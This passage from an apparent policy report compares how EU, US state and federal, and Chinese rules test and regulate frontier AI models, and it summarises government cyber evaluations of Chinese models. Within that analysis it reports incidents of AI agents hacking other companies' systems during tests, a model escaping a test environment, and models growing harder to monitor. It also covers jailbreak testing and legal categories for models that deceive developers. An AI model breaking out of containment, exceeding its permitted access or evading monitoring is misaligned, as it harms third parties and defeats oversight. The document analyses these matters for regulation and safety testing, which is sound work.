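- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including a model copying its own weights out of the company
- ten days for a death
- fifteen days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights

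The reporting period starts when the developer learns that its model was involved, and a reasonable suspicion is enough to require a report. Updates are then due at least every four weeks, and a final report within 60 days after the incident is resolved.

### What the AI Office can do about a weak threshold

This procedure has no equivalent of the 90 percent mark in China's output test. The developer writes the tiers, runs most of the tests and decides which tier is too dangerous. One tier must remain unreached, so there is always a next level to watch for, but the developer can still call the level already reached acceptable.

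One reason for leaving out a number is that nobody knows what score on a biology test corresponds to a tolerable chance of an epidemic. Any figure legislators chose would also probably be out of date within a year or two, and developers could train models to reach a published score without reducing the danger.

However, the Code requires a developer's tiers to be "appropriate" and the developer to justify them. If a developer decided that a model was acceptable unless it could guide an amateur through every step of making a weapon, the AI Office could demand the reasoning and test data behind that choice. If the answer was insufficient, the Office could evaluate the model itself, as Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains. The Commission can then require the developer to reduce the risk and, in extreme cases, can restrict, withdraw or recall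 the model, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). Fines go up to 15 million euros or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so the percentage sets the maximum for any company with a turnover above 500 million euros.

Using these strong powers takes people who can tell a weak evaluation from a good one. The drafting chairs wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 staff and to recruit more like Britain's AI Security Institute, which pays technical experts unusually high salaries. The Commission has since gained a scientific panel of 60 independent experts and a lead scientific adviser, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*, and it is building secure facilities to test models itself. Until those facilities are working, officials mostly have to judge a developer's thresholds from evidence the developer supplies.

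### How far the EU's test excludes content

The EU's duties cover some content risks. The legal definition of systemic risk mentions fundamental rights and society as a whole, and recital 110 of the Act gives the spread of illegal, false or discriminatory content as an example. The Code's list of risk types, as ALLAI summarises it, includes harm to democratic processes. When enforcement began in August 2026, the Commission listed threats to fundamental rights alongside the four named risks, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

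In the Chinese test, a single answer that incites subversion counts as a fault, regardless of who reads it or whether it persuades anyone. But a single false or hateful answer is weak evidence of systemic risk under the EU's definition, because a much weaker model could have produced it too.

Harmful manipulation comes closest to the line between testing capability and testing content. A tester might measure whether conversations with a model change people's political views more than a leaflet or a human campaigner does. The result would be evidence of the model's power to persuade, whether its statements were true or false and whether they favoured the government or opposed it. A Chinese tester would check the same conversations for anything on the list of 31 risks, so persuading millions of people of an approved opinion would not count against the model.

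Another borderline requirement concerns the model report, in which the developer must tell the AI Office which topics its model should refuse and provide the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation. Officials can therefore see a company's content policy, but the Code gives them no list of forbidden topics to check it against.

The rules are also looser for risks outside the four named ones. The developer decides whether these risks apply to its model, and it can use other criteria if capability tiers don't suit them. A developer could conclude that its model creates a systemic risk of discrimination, say because thousands of employers use it to screen job applicants. It could also leave that risk out after concluding that weaker models discriminate just as much. The Act's text leaves room for both conclusions, and the AI Office would have to decide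 whether to challenge the second.

The EU regulates most harmful output through other rules. When sexually explicit fake images made with the chatbot Grok appeared on X in January 2026, the Commission opened an investigation under the Digital Services Act, its law on online platforms. *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that the AI Act also bans some generated imagery, but this ban is separate from the Act's provisions on systemic risk.

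### Who has signed

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 signatories of the whole Code in September 2026, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and France's Mistral AI. Several are small companies that probably have no model above the compute threshold, so the safety chapter has little practical effect on them. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter and must show by other means that it meets the transparency and copyright rules.

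Meta has not signed the Code. According to TechInformed, the company said that the Code set Europe "down the wrong path". Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories can expect less scrutiny and smaller fines than companies that refuse to sign.

No Chinese developer is on the list either. DeepSeek, Alibaba and the others would still have to comply with Article 55 if they placed a model with systemic risk on the EU market, even if they released its weights openly. It is less clear which of their models qualify. Article 51 sets no parameter threshold, although a summary accompanying Zhang Ying's article on the Chinese news site Huxiu (2026) gives one of 70 billion. By the rule of thumb above, a model of that size would need about 24 trillion tokens of training data to reach 10²⁵ operations, and more if it used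 only some of its parameters for each token.

Zhang sees problems for Chinese developers whether or not they sign EU codes. If they sign to win European customers, they may run into Chinese restrictions on sending the weights of advanced models abroad. If they don't, they face higher compliance costs and have no say in how the rules develop. European demand for Chinese models is growing, partly because they are cheap and partly because companies worry that the US government could cut off access to American ones. Siemens, for example, is building Alibaba's Qwen models into its product-management software.

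### Enforcement up to the end of November 2026

The duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Shortly before that date, the public learned that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, and Anthropic admitted that its Claude models had broken into three companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. Both developers told the Commission before they told the public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

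The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mondaq gives the date as 29 August, while Mätzler, whose firm represents developers in dealings with the Office, gives 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. One set concerned security, external evaluation and the monitoring of models after release. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

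The Commission at first declined to name the companies it had asked about safety. In October, Henna Virkkunen, its executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, confirmed that OpenAI and Anthropic were among them (cash.ch, *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*). She added that a company that calls its system very dangerous should not put it on the market.

*‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers such incidents. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) says the question is whether the law applies to models that escape from testing. Article 55 refers to risks from "the development, the placing on the market, or the use" of a model, which supports the Commission's position. But the duties fall on providers, and a developer could argue that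 it isn't yet the provider of a model it hasn't released. OpenAI and Anthropic would have trouble making that argument under the Code, because they signed it and it covers development before release.

On 6 November the Commission sent both companies more questions, asking how many incidents there had been, which of them affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, it also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. Officials were still analysing the answers to the first requests, and Virkkunen described a formal investigation only as a possibility.

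Several civil-society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell wanted the Commission to go further. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, they argued that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. They called for the EU to check those claims independently and to follow up its questions with evaluations, fines and removal from the market if necessary.

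Virkkunen's remarks in Lisbon in November support their concern. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports her saying that OpenAI and Anthropic had reported incidents as the law requires, but that the Commission had no overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She also called testing by outside experts an obligation under the AI Act. A developer that hasn't signed the Code could dispute this, because Article 55 requires adversarial testing but doesn't specify who must do it, and the detailed rules on external evaluators are in the Code.

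She said companies themselves are sometimes unaware of what their agents are doing. In such a case, the Code's five-day deadline for reporting a cyberattack would not have started.

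## US state laws and the voluntary federal programme

In the United States, the legal duties aimed at catastrophic AI risk come from state laws. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes it as the first law of its kind in the country and as milder than SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024. New York and Illinois have since copied most of SB 53's definitions.

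### What California means by a catastrophe

AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a copy of the law in an online archive of AI legislation, gives the definition. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does one of these things:

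- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carries out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or does something without such oversight that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
- evades the control of its developer or user

The definition excludes some very large harms. The harm must result from a single incident, so ten thousand separate frauds of $200,000 each would not qualify, even though they would cost $2 billion in total. A fall in a company's share price doesn't count as property damage.

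The wording on cyberattacks in California's SB 53 is also narrow. If a criminal directs a model step by step through an attack on a power grid, the attack appears to fall outside the definition because a human is overseeing it. The EU's Code of Practice covers such attacks and large-scale manipulation, which SB 53 leaves out. SB 53 also leaves out political content and discrimination, so a developer could comply without asking its model any of the questions in a Chinese provider's question bank.

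California excludes information that people can already find elsewhere in substantially similar form, so a tester has to assess what the model adds, as under the EU's Code. But that other source can't be a foundation model, so a developer can't excuse a dangerous answer by showing that a rival's chatbot gives the same one.

### Which developers the law covers

SB 53 applies to models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. By the rule of thumb used above, a model with a trillion parameters would exceed this threshold at about 17 trillion training tokens. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by reward), so a developer can reach the threshold by continuing to train an older model.

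Anyone who trains such a model, or starts to, is a "frontier developer". A "large frontier developer" is one whose revenue, including that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. Most duties apply only to large frontier developers. A smaller frontier developer must publish basic facts about a new model, such as its release date, languages and intended uses, but not a risk assessment. It must also report serious incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

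SB 53's civil penalties apply only to large developers. A young company with billions from investors but little revenue could therefore train one of the world's most powerful models, fail to report an incident and face no fine under the law. In its findings, the legislature acknowledged that smaller companies' models may pose catastrophic risks in future and that the state may then need more legislation.

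SB 53 has no special exemption for developers of open-weight models. It counts a model as deployed when its developer makes it available to others for use, modification or copying, so a developer that posts the weights for download must publish a report. China's Interim Measures, by contrast, apply only once someone runs the model as a public service. SB 53 isn't expressly limited to companies based in California, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes that it may apply to developers elsewhere.

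### Does SB 53 require a test?

SB 53 prescribes no particular test. It requires a large developer to publish a "frontier AI framework", which is a frontier safety policy that the developer is legally bound to follow. The framework must describe how the developer approaches ten subjects, including:

- how it defines and assesses thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk
- what safeguards it applies after those assessments
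- how it reviews the results before it releases a model or uses it extensively inside the company
- how it uses outside parties to assess risks and safeguards
- how it protects unreleased weights from theft

A large developer must also publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new or substantially changed model. The report must summarise the catastrophic-risk assessments made under the developer's framework, their results and how far outside evaluators took part. The developer can include this information in a system card, a technical document about the model that many companies already publish.

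The effect of California's law depends on what a developer has promised. If a company commits to testing every model with its refusals removed and having outside biologists check the results, it breaks the law by skipping the biologists. Another company could leave them out without breaking its framework if it had committed only to a short questionnaire marked by its own staff.

This gives developers a reason to promise less. Publication pushes them to promise more, because customers, journalists and rival researchers can point out that a framework is weak, although they can't fine the developer for it.

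The Attorney General could argue that a developer that did no testing at all had failed to comply with SB 53, because its framework must describe how it assesses capabilities and its transparency report must summarise assessments and their results. The law therefore assumes that a large developer will assess its models in some way, but lets the developer decide how thoroughly. It has no equivalent of the EU Code's requirement for state-of-the-art elicitation or of China's 90 percent pass mark.

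Developers can also revise the promises in their frameworks. They must review the framework every year, and if they change it materially, they must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law doesn't require state approval for these changes, nor does it forbid changes that weaken the framework.

SB 53 covers models that the public can't use yet. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models. They must do this every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. These summaries are confidential. Developers may redact their public documents to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, but they must explain the redactions as far as they can and keep the full text for five years.

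### Incidents, fines and informants

A frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

Few incidents would qualify. Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised counts. Theft of or tampering with a model's weights, or loss of control of a model, counts only if someone is injured or killed. An incident also counts, even without injury, if a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

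An attack like the one OpenAI's agents made on Hugging Face injures nobody, so it would count as a catastrophe under California's law only if it caused more than $1 billion in damage. Otherwise, California's duty to report would depend on whether the agents had deceived OpenAI and how much extra danger the deception revealed. Under the EU's Code, a serious cybersecurity breach is enough to require a report.

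California's legislators narrowed these categories late in the process. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, amendments limited several kinds of incident to those that cause actual harm, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and removed the assessments of internal use from the public documents. Anthropic, which would have to comply with the law, supported the bill.

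The maximum penalty of $1 million applies to each violation. Large developers can be penalised for failing to publish a compliant document, failing to report an incident, making a misleading statement or breaking their own framework. Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty. For a company just above the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2 percent of annual revenue, while the EU's maximum fine for the same company would be at least 3 percent.

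To enforce the law, the Attorney General also has to find out that something is wrong. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that enforcement will have to rely on media reports, whistleblower tips and the Attorney General's own suspicions. That seems right for the quality of the tests, because the state receives incident reports and summaries from developers but SB 53 gives it no routine way to check a summary against the underlying results.

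The law bars developers from retaliating against employees who assess or manage the risk of critical incidents and who report a specific and substantial danger, or a breach of the law, to the authorities. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to the person who made the report. The late amendments removed protection for contractors, which could matter if a developer hires outsiders to do much of its testing.

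### What New York and Illinois add

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act started as a tougher bill. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that legislators dropped a duty to hire third-party auditors before they passed it. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated further changes that replaced much of the text with language from California's law. Maximum penalties fell from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports that Hochul signed the original act on 19 December 2025 and the amendment on 27 March 2026.

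Illinois's governor, JB Pritzker, signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. The act differs from the California and New York laws mainly in requiring developers to hire an independent auditor, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). All three states use the same definition of catastrophic risk, the same compute and revenue thresholds, and the same 24-hour deadline for reporting imminent danger.

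| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with the framework and audit duties a year later |
| Ordinary incident report | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
| Disclosure statement to the state | None | Every two years | Every year |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year |
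| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

The amending bill in the New York State Senate (2026) differs slightly from California's law. New York developers must describe "in detail" how they handle the ten subjects, while California developers need only describe how they approach them. New York's wording gives officials a better argument against a vague framework, but it still doesn't specify which tests to run.

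New York also creates an office within its Department of Financial Services to run the law. From 2027, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state unless it has a current disclosure statement on file with this office. The statement covers the company's name, addresses, main owners and contacts. Unlike China's filing, it contains no test results, and the act does not require officials to try out the model before accepting the statement. A company that fails to file can face a penalty of $1,000 a day, plus its unpaid share of the office's costs.

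The office's power to make rules may make it more important. It can consider requiring developers to publish or report more information, including after an incident. New York could then learn more about developers' testing without a new statute, although the act doesn't clearly allow the office to set a pass mark for those tests.

### What an Illinois auditor will check

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large developers, from 1 January 2028, to hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance with the state's rules on frameworks and transparency. The auditor must have access to technical experts in the safety of frontier models. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the audit's result.

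The auditor must have access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including the unredacted versions of documents the developer has published. Its report must cover whether the developer substantially complied, any material departures from the rules and the reasons for them, and the quality of the developer's internal controls. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

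This solves part of California's enforcement problem. If a developer claims that outside biologists tested its model, the auditor can check by asking for the contract and the results.

However, the auditor checks compliance, and the act doesn't require it to test the model. In the earlier example, the company's framework promises only a short questionnaire. If the auditor finds that staff gave the model the questionnaire and recorded its answers, it could truthfully report that the company kept its promise. The auditor may recommend better procedures where it finds departures from the rules, but the act doesn't make it responsible for deciding whether the developer's thresholds are safe.

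Illinois officials may see less than the auditor does, because developers send them a redacted report. Even when officials ask for access, the act allows redactions for trade secrets, security and public safety. The state can fine a developer that fails to arrange an audit. There is no separate penalty for unfavourable findings, but the Attorney General could use them as evidence that the developer broke its framework.

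### California's new rules for auditors

CIO Dive reports that California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills on AI auditing together in September 2026. SB 813 covers independent assessment of AI systems, and AB 1405 sets up a register of AI auditors.

California's SB 813 takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, it creates a voluntary framework under the state's Government Operations Agency. "Independent verification organizations" will assess AI models and systems, and the state will set requirements for their expertise, methods and independence. McNerney, the state senator who wrote the bill, presented it as a response to the federal government's failure to act.

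The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) analyses an earlier version of the bill, from June. That version provided for minimum standards to check whether a system obeys state law and advanced standards to check whether it goes well beyond the law. The advanced assessment would have considered whether the remaining risk was acceptable, given how people might use or misuse the system. That question is harder than the one an Illinois auditor must answer, because a developer could follow its own framework perfectly and still do poorly on this assessment. Failing to meet a standard would not by itself have created liability.

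California's AB 1405 regulates auditors. A version that CalMatters published before final passage required the state to open its register of auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, anyone offering or carrying out audits covered by the bill would have to be registered, and the public could report auditors' misconduct on the register's website. Illinois's audit requirement begins a year earlier, so developers may have to choose their first auditors before California's register exists.

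Neither California bill requires a developer to hire an auditor, so for now a developer that expects a bad result there can decline to be assessed. The bills could still help build an auditing profession that a later law, in California or elsewhere, could rely on, and a favourable assessment might help a company sell to cautious customers.

At least one large developer has asked for more. The committee's analysis quotes a June 2026 essay in which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for mandatory third-party testing of models above a compute threshold. The tests would cover cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could accelerate the other three risks. He compared frontier models to aircraft and wanted the authorities to be able to block or reverse a release. Anthropic has a commercial interest in such a rule, since a large company can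 absorb the cost of testing more easily than a small competitor. Even so, Amodei's proposal includes a set list of dangers to test for and a power to stop a release, both of which the state laws lack.

### A dangerous model launched anyway

In the spring of 2028, an invented company with $2 billion in annual revenue finishes a model that is well above the compute threshold. Its testers find that the model can guide an untrained person through most of the steps to produce a dangerous pathogen. Under its framework, the company cannot release such a model until the safeguards have withstood a month of attempts to break them. A competitor is about to launch, so the company releases the model after a week.

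The company has now broken its own framework. California's Attorney General can sue for up to $1 million, and the attorneys general of New York and Illinois can each seek up to $1 million for a first violation. In Illinois, the next audit should also reveal the shortened testing if nobody has reported it by then.

Suppose the company also wrote in its transparency report that it had followed its framework. That statement would be materially misleading, and if the courts treated it as a second violation, the maximum penalty would rise to $2 million in California and $4 million in each of the other two states. The $10 million total is 0.5 percent of the company's revenue. A company that expects to earn more than $10 million from launching three weeks early might decide to launch and pay the penalties.

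None of the three laws specifically empowers officials to stop the launch or order the company to withdraw the model, so the state would have to rely on another law. In the EU, the Commission could restrict or recall the model. In China, the company could not offer a chatbot to the public before completing its filing, although the filing might never reveal the biological danger.

The outcome would change if the company had a weaker framework, which promised only that senior managers would "consider" the test results before launch. If they considered the results and then approved the release, the company would have kept its promise. It would still have to publish a summary of the assessment and its result, perhaps with the most dangerous details removed. The states could learn from the summary that the model helps amateurs make pathogens, but they could not fine the company under these laws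 for releasing the model.

The company could also weaken a strict framework just before launch. It would have to publish the new version with a justification within 30 days, which could be after the model was on sale. An Attorney General might argue that the company made the change to escape the rule and that its published justification was misleading. That case would be much harder to win than one about a skipped test.

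If someone later used the model in an attack that injured more than 50 people, the company would have to report the incident within 15 days in California and within 72 hours in New York and Illinois. The acts don't stop victims from seeking compensation under other laws, but New York and Illinois bar private lawsuits over violations of the acts themselves.

### The federal programme

The federal government offers to test models before release, but developers can decline. Under an executive order of 2 June 2026, developers may give the government access to powerful models up to 30 days before launch, mainly so it can test their cyber capabilities. The White House cancelled a first version of the order in May, and it cut the early access period from 90 days to 30 while drafting the order.

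The shorter period limits what testers can learn. They can put a model through a series of automated hacking exercises in a few days, but measuring how much it helps an untrained person in a laboratory takes far longer, because it requires recruiting participants and waiting while they work. Thirty days is also the maximum, so a developer could take part in the programme while handing over its model only a week before launch.

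Cyber testing fills one gap in the state laws because government testers can examine how well a model helps a human attacker, a kind of danger that California's definition largely leaves out. But officials would learn little about the risks of biological weapons or loss of control from good results on cyber tests.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the Commerce Department, is the federal government's main civilian body for testing AI models. It was called the US AI Safety Institute until 2025. CAISI has expertise that state governments would struggle to build, and it has also tested Chinese models. It does not license models, so a worrying test result can inform a developer's decision but does not determine it.

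State law could give these voluntary tests some legal force. Under California's SB 53, a developer's framework must describe how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risk. If the framework said the developer would give CAISI every frontier model 30 days before release, the developer would have to do so or risk a fine. Giving CAISI the model would not itself count as deployment, because SB 53 exempts access given mainly for evaluation. The developer could therefore wait until the public launch to publish its transparency report.

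The same applies to the accord that President Donald Trump and six technology companies signed at the White House on 29 September 2026. According to the Associated Press, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed to police themselves through internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord has no legal force, although Trump called it morally binding. It goes further than California's SB 53 in one respect, because that law doesn't require an auditor. But a signatory that never hires an auditor breaks the law only if it has repeated the promise in its framework or misled people about keeping it.

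### Can Washington override the states?

Congress can override state laws by passing a federal one, and some members have tried. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December, Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The task force would still have to persuade judges that a given law conflicts with federal law or the Constitution, because an executive order cannot repeal a state law. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act eight days after the order.

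The states wrote their laws with federal action in mind. California's SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it or where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal body. California may also let developers follow an equivalent federal rule on incident reports instead of its own. New York has a similar arrangement but requires copies of the reports.

Illinois is stricter and will accept compliance with a federal rule in place of its act only if that rule also requires independent audits at least equivalent to its own. Neither a voluntary accord nor a federal copy of SB 53 would meet this condition. But if Congress passed such a copy and barred states from requiring more, Illinois would lose its audit requirement before the first audits began or soon after.

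This is why Americans for Responsible Innovation objects to SB 53 as a national model. A law that is useful as one state's minimum could do harm as a national maximum, because it would remove stricter state rules without giving federal officials a test to enforce. Newsom has also asked Washington to do more, calling for "sustained action from every level of government" when he signed the auditing bills, according to MLex's *California enacts AI bills setting new standards for third-party audits* (2026).

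## What capability tests have found in Chinese models

DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) offer chatbots to the public in mainland China, so the pre-launch content test applies to them. Officials can't tell from a pass whether the model behind a chatbot could break into a company's network.

Government testers in the United States and Britain have published far more about Chinese models' abilities in cyber than in biology, and very little about loss of control.

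### Which version the testers used

A Chinese company files a service with regulators, but foreign testers usually download the model's weights and run them on their own computers, where the model may behave differently. A company can add filters to its service, give the model standing instructions and ban users who misuse it. Someone who downloads the weights gets only the refusals that the developer trained into the model, and can try to remove them. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) warns that the developers' own interfaces might give different results, especially on security and safeguards.

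| Model | Results published | Version tested | What the testers looked at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | July 2026 | A hosted copy, before the weights were public | Cyber ability |
| GLM-5.2 (Z.ai) | July 2026 | Downloaded weights | General and cyber ability, hijacking, malicious cyber requests, sensitive biology questions |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | May 2026 | Weights on CAISI's servers | General ability, including cyber |
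| Kimi K2 Thinking (Moonshot) | December 2025 | Open-weight model | General and cyber ability, Chinese state narratives |
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | September 2025 | Weights run locally | General and cyber ability, hijacking, malicious requests, Chinese state narratives |

Only the Kimi K3 test could have used a company's own service, and the testers don't say who hosted the model. The weights are the right thing to test for hacking or weapons capabilities, because an attacker can choose the version with the fewest safeguards. But the results can't show how well a filed chatbot would refuse the same requests.

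### Kimi K3 and a simulated break-in

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. A week later, CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) jointly published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Moonshot has since released the weights, according to TechInformed.

The first test, ExploitBench, comes from Carnegie Mellon University. It uses 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. For each flaw, the model has to build the most powerful attack it can. The model earns credit for each stage it reaches, from crashing the program up to arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker take over the target.

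Kimi K3 scored 32 percent in a study of cyberattack ability, while the top US models averaged 76.2 percent (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). Kimi K3 never achieved arbitrary code execution, but the strongest models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws tested.

In the second test, the model attacks a simulated company network called The Last Ones. The attack takes 32 steps across about 20 machines, and a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best US models reached step 28.5.

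Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, which those averages don't show. The two most successful US models did so in six and seven out of ten. With so few attempts, Kimi K3's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1 percent to about 45 percent. If it is 10 percent, an attacker who makes five independent attempts has a 41 percent chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.9⁵).

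The simulated network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its designers had deliberately left a route through it. UK AISI and CAISI conclude that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own if someone directed it and gave it initial access.

The testers switched off the filters around the closed US models to measure their full ability, but the public uses those models with the filters on. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. For a criminal, the practical gap between the models is therefore probably smaller than the gap in their scores.

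Because of how Kimi K3 was hosted, the testers could run only a few cyber evaluations, and they based their overall estimate of its cyber ability on ExploitBench alone. Separately, the US firm Frontier Security reported that Kimi K3 had escaped from a test environment made by AISI, according to The Straits Times' *China’s top AI model evaded testing environment, researchers say*.

### How far behind the US frontier

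CAISI published its report on GLM-5.2 two weeks before the Kimi K3 results. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's cyber abilities were similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.2 scored 21.4 percent, compared with 40.7 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 57.2 percent for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. GLM-5.2 scored 24 percent on the same benchmark in the later joint assessment, so differences of two or three points between models mean little.

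DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse in an earlier evaluation. CAISI (2026) compared it with GPT-5.5, the smaller GPT-5.4 mini and Opus 4.6 on nine benchmarks covering cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. Overall, DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the US frontier.

To turn test scores into months, CAISI borrows a method from school examinations. It treats the models as students and the tasks as exam questions. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the model solves the task with probability

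p = 1 / (1 + e^(δ − θ)).

A model has an even chance of solving a task whose difficulty equals its ability. CAISI finds the values of ability (θ) and difficulty (δ) that best fit the results, then puts ability on a scale where 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten.

DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 on this scale and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. The 460-point gap means that GPT-5.5's odds of solving a task are about 14 times higher (10^(460/400)). If DeepSeek V4 Pro has an even chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93 percent of the time. CAISI then looks for an older US model with similar ability to the Chinese one, which in this case was GPT-5, released about eight months before DeepSeek V4 Pro.

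DeepSeek's own results suggested a gap of about two months. CAISI's estimate is probably closer to the truth, because it chose its benchmarks before seeing the results and included some that developers could not easily train on. CAISI is part of the US government, which wants American AI to win, but a developer choosing which results to publish has at least as strong an incentive to make its model look good.

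The eight-month figure covers general ability. The evaluation had only one cyber benchmark, a set of hacking puzzles. From a sample of them, CAISI estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro would solve 32 percent, the same as GPT-5.4 mini. Opus 4.6 solved 46 percent and GPT-5.5 solved 71 percent.

In July 2026, Britain's AISI separately estimated in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that these models were four to seven months behind, down from six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, which ranged from exercises for technically minded beginners to problems for experts with ten years' experience. It also ran the models on The Last Ones.

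On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched US models released four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4 Pro matched one released five months earlier. On the simulated network, GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was just under seven months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse there than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and itself behind the frontier. The range of four to seven months therefore fits GLM-5.2 well but understates DeepSeek V4 Pro's lag on long attacks.

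AISI gives less weight to the network results because it has fewer networks than short tasks. It also made no special effort to elicit the open-weight models' full ability, so it probably underestimated them slightly. It did not use the developers' own services, and it tested only cyber skills.

Low prices could partly make up for the lag. At advertised prices, a full run on the simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, so an attacker could buy about 70 DeepSeek runs for the price of one Opus run. The extra runs would help only if DeepSeek V4 Pro sometimes succeeded.

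The gap gives defenders time to study what the best closed models can do and fix weaknesses before anyone can download a model with similar abilities and no working safeguards. AISI doesn't know how long the gap will last. It warns that its results don't predict whether open-weight models will match the sudden jump in cyber ability it saw in Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in April 2026. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) suggested in late November that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind.

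The lag also matters for EU law, which ties systemic risk to the abilities of the most advanced models. A Chinese model could be good enough at hacking to threaten a hospital and still be half a year behind those models, although its training compute might bring it under the AI Act anyway.

### Malicious requests

CAISI tested GLM-5.2 with 30 requests for help with cyberattacks, each with a clearly malicious or unauthorised purpose. The model refused most of them, even when CAISI added the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around refusals. But it never refused when CAISI asked it to build working attacks in 10 ExploitBench tasks.

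The ExploitBench tasks lacked the openly malicious wording of the 30 requests. A company that reported only the result on the 30 requests could truthfully call its model resistant to misuse, even though the same model would help anyone who didn't mention a malicious purpose. Security researchers build such attacks for legitimate reasons, so a developer can't simply train the model to refuse all of this work.

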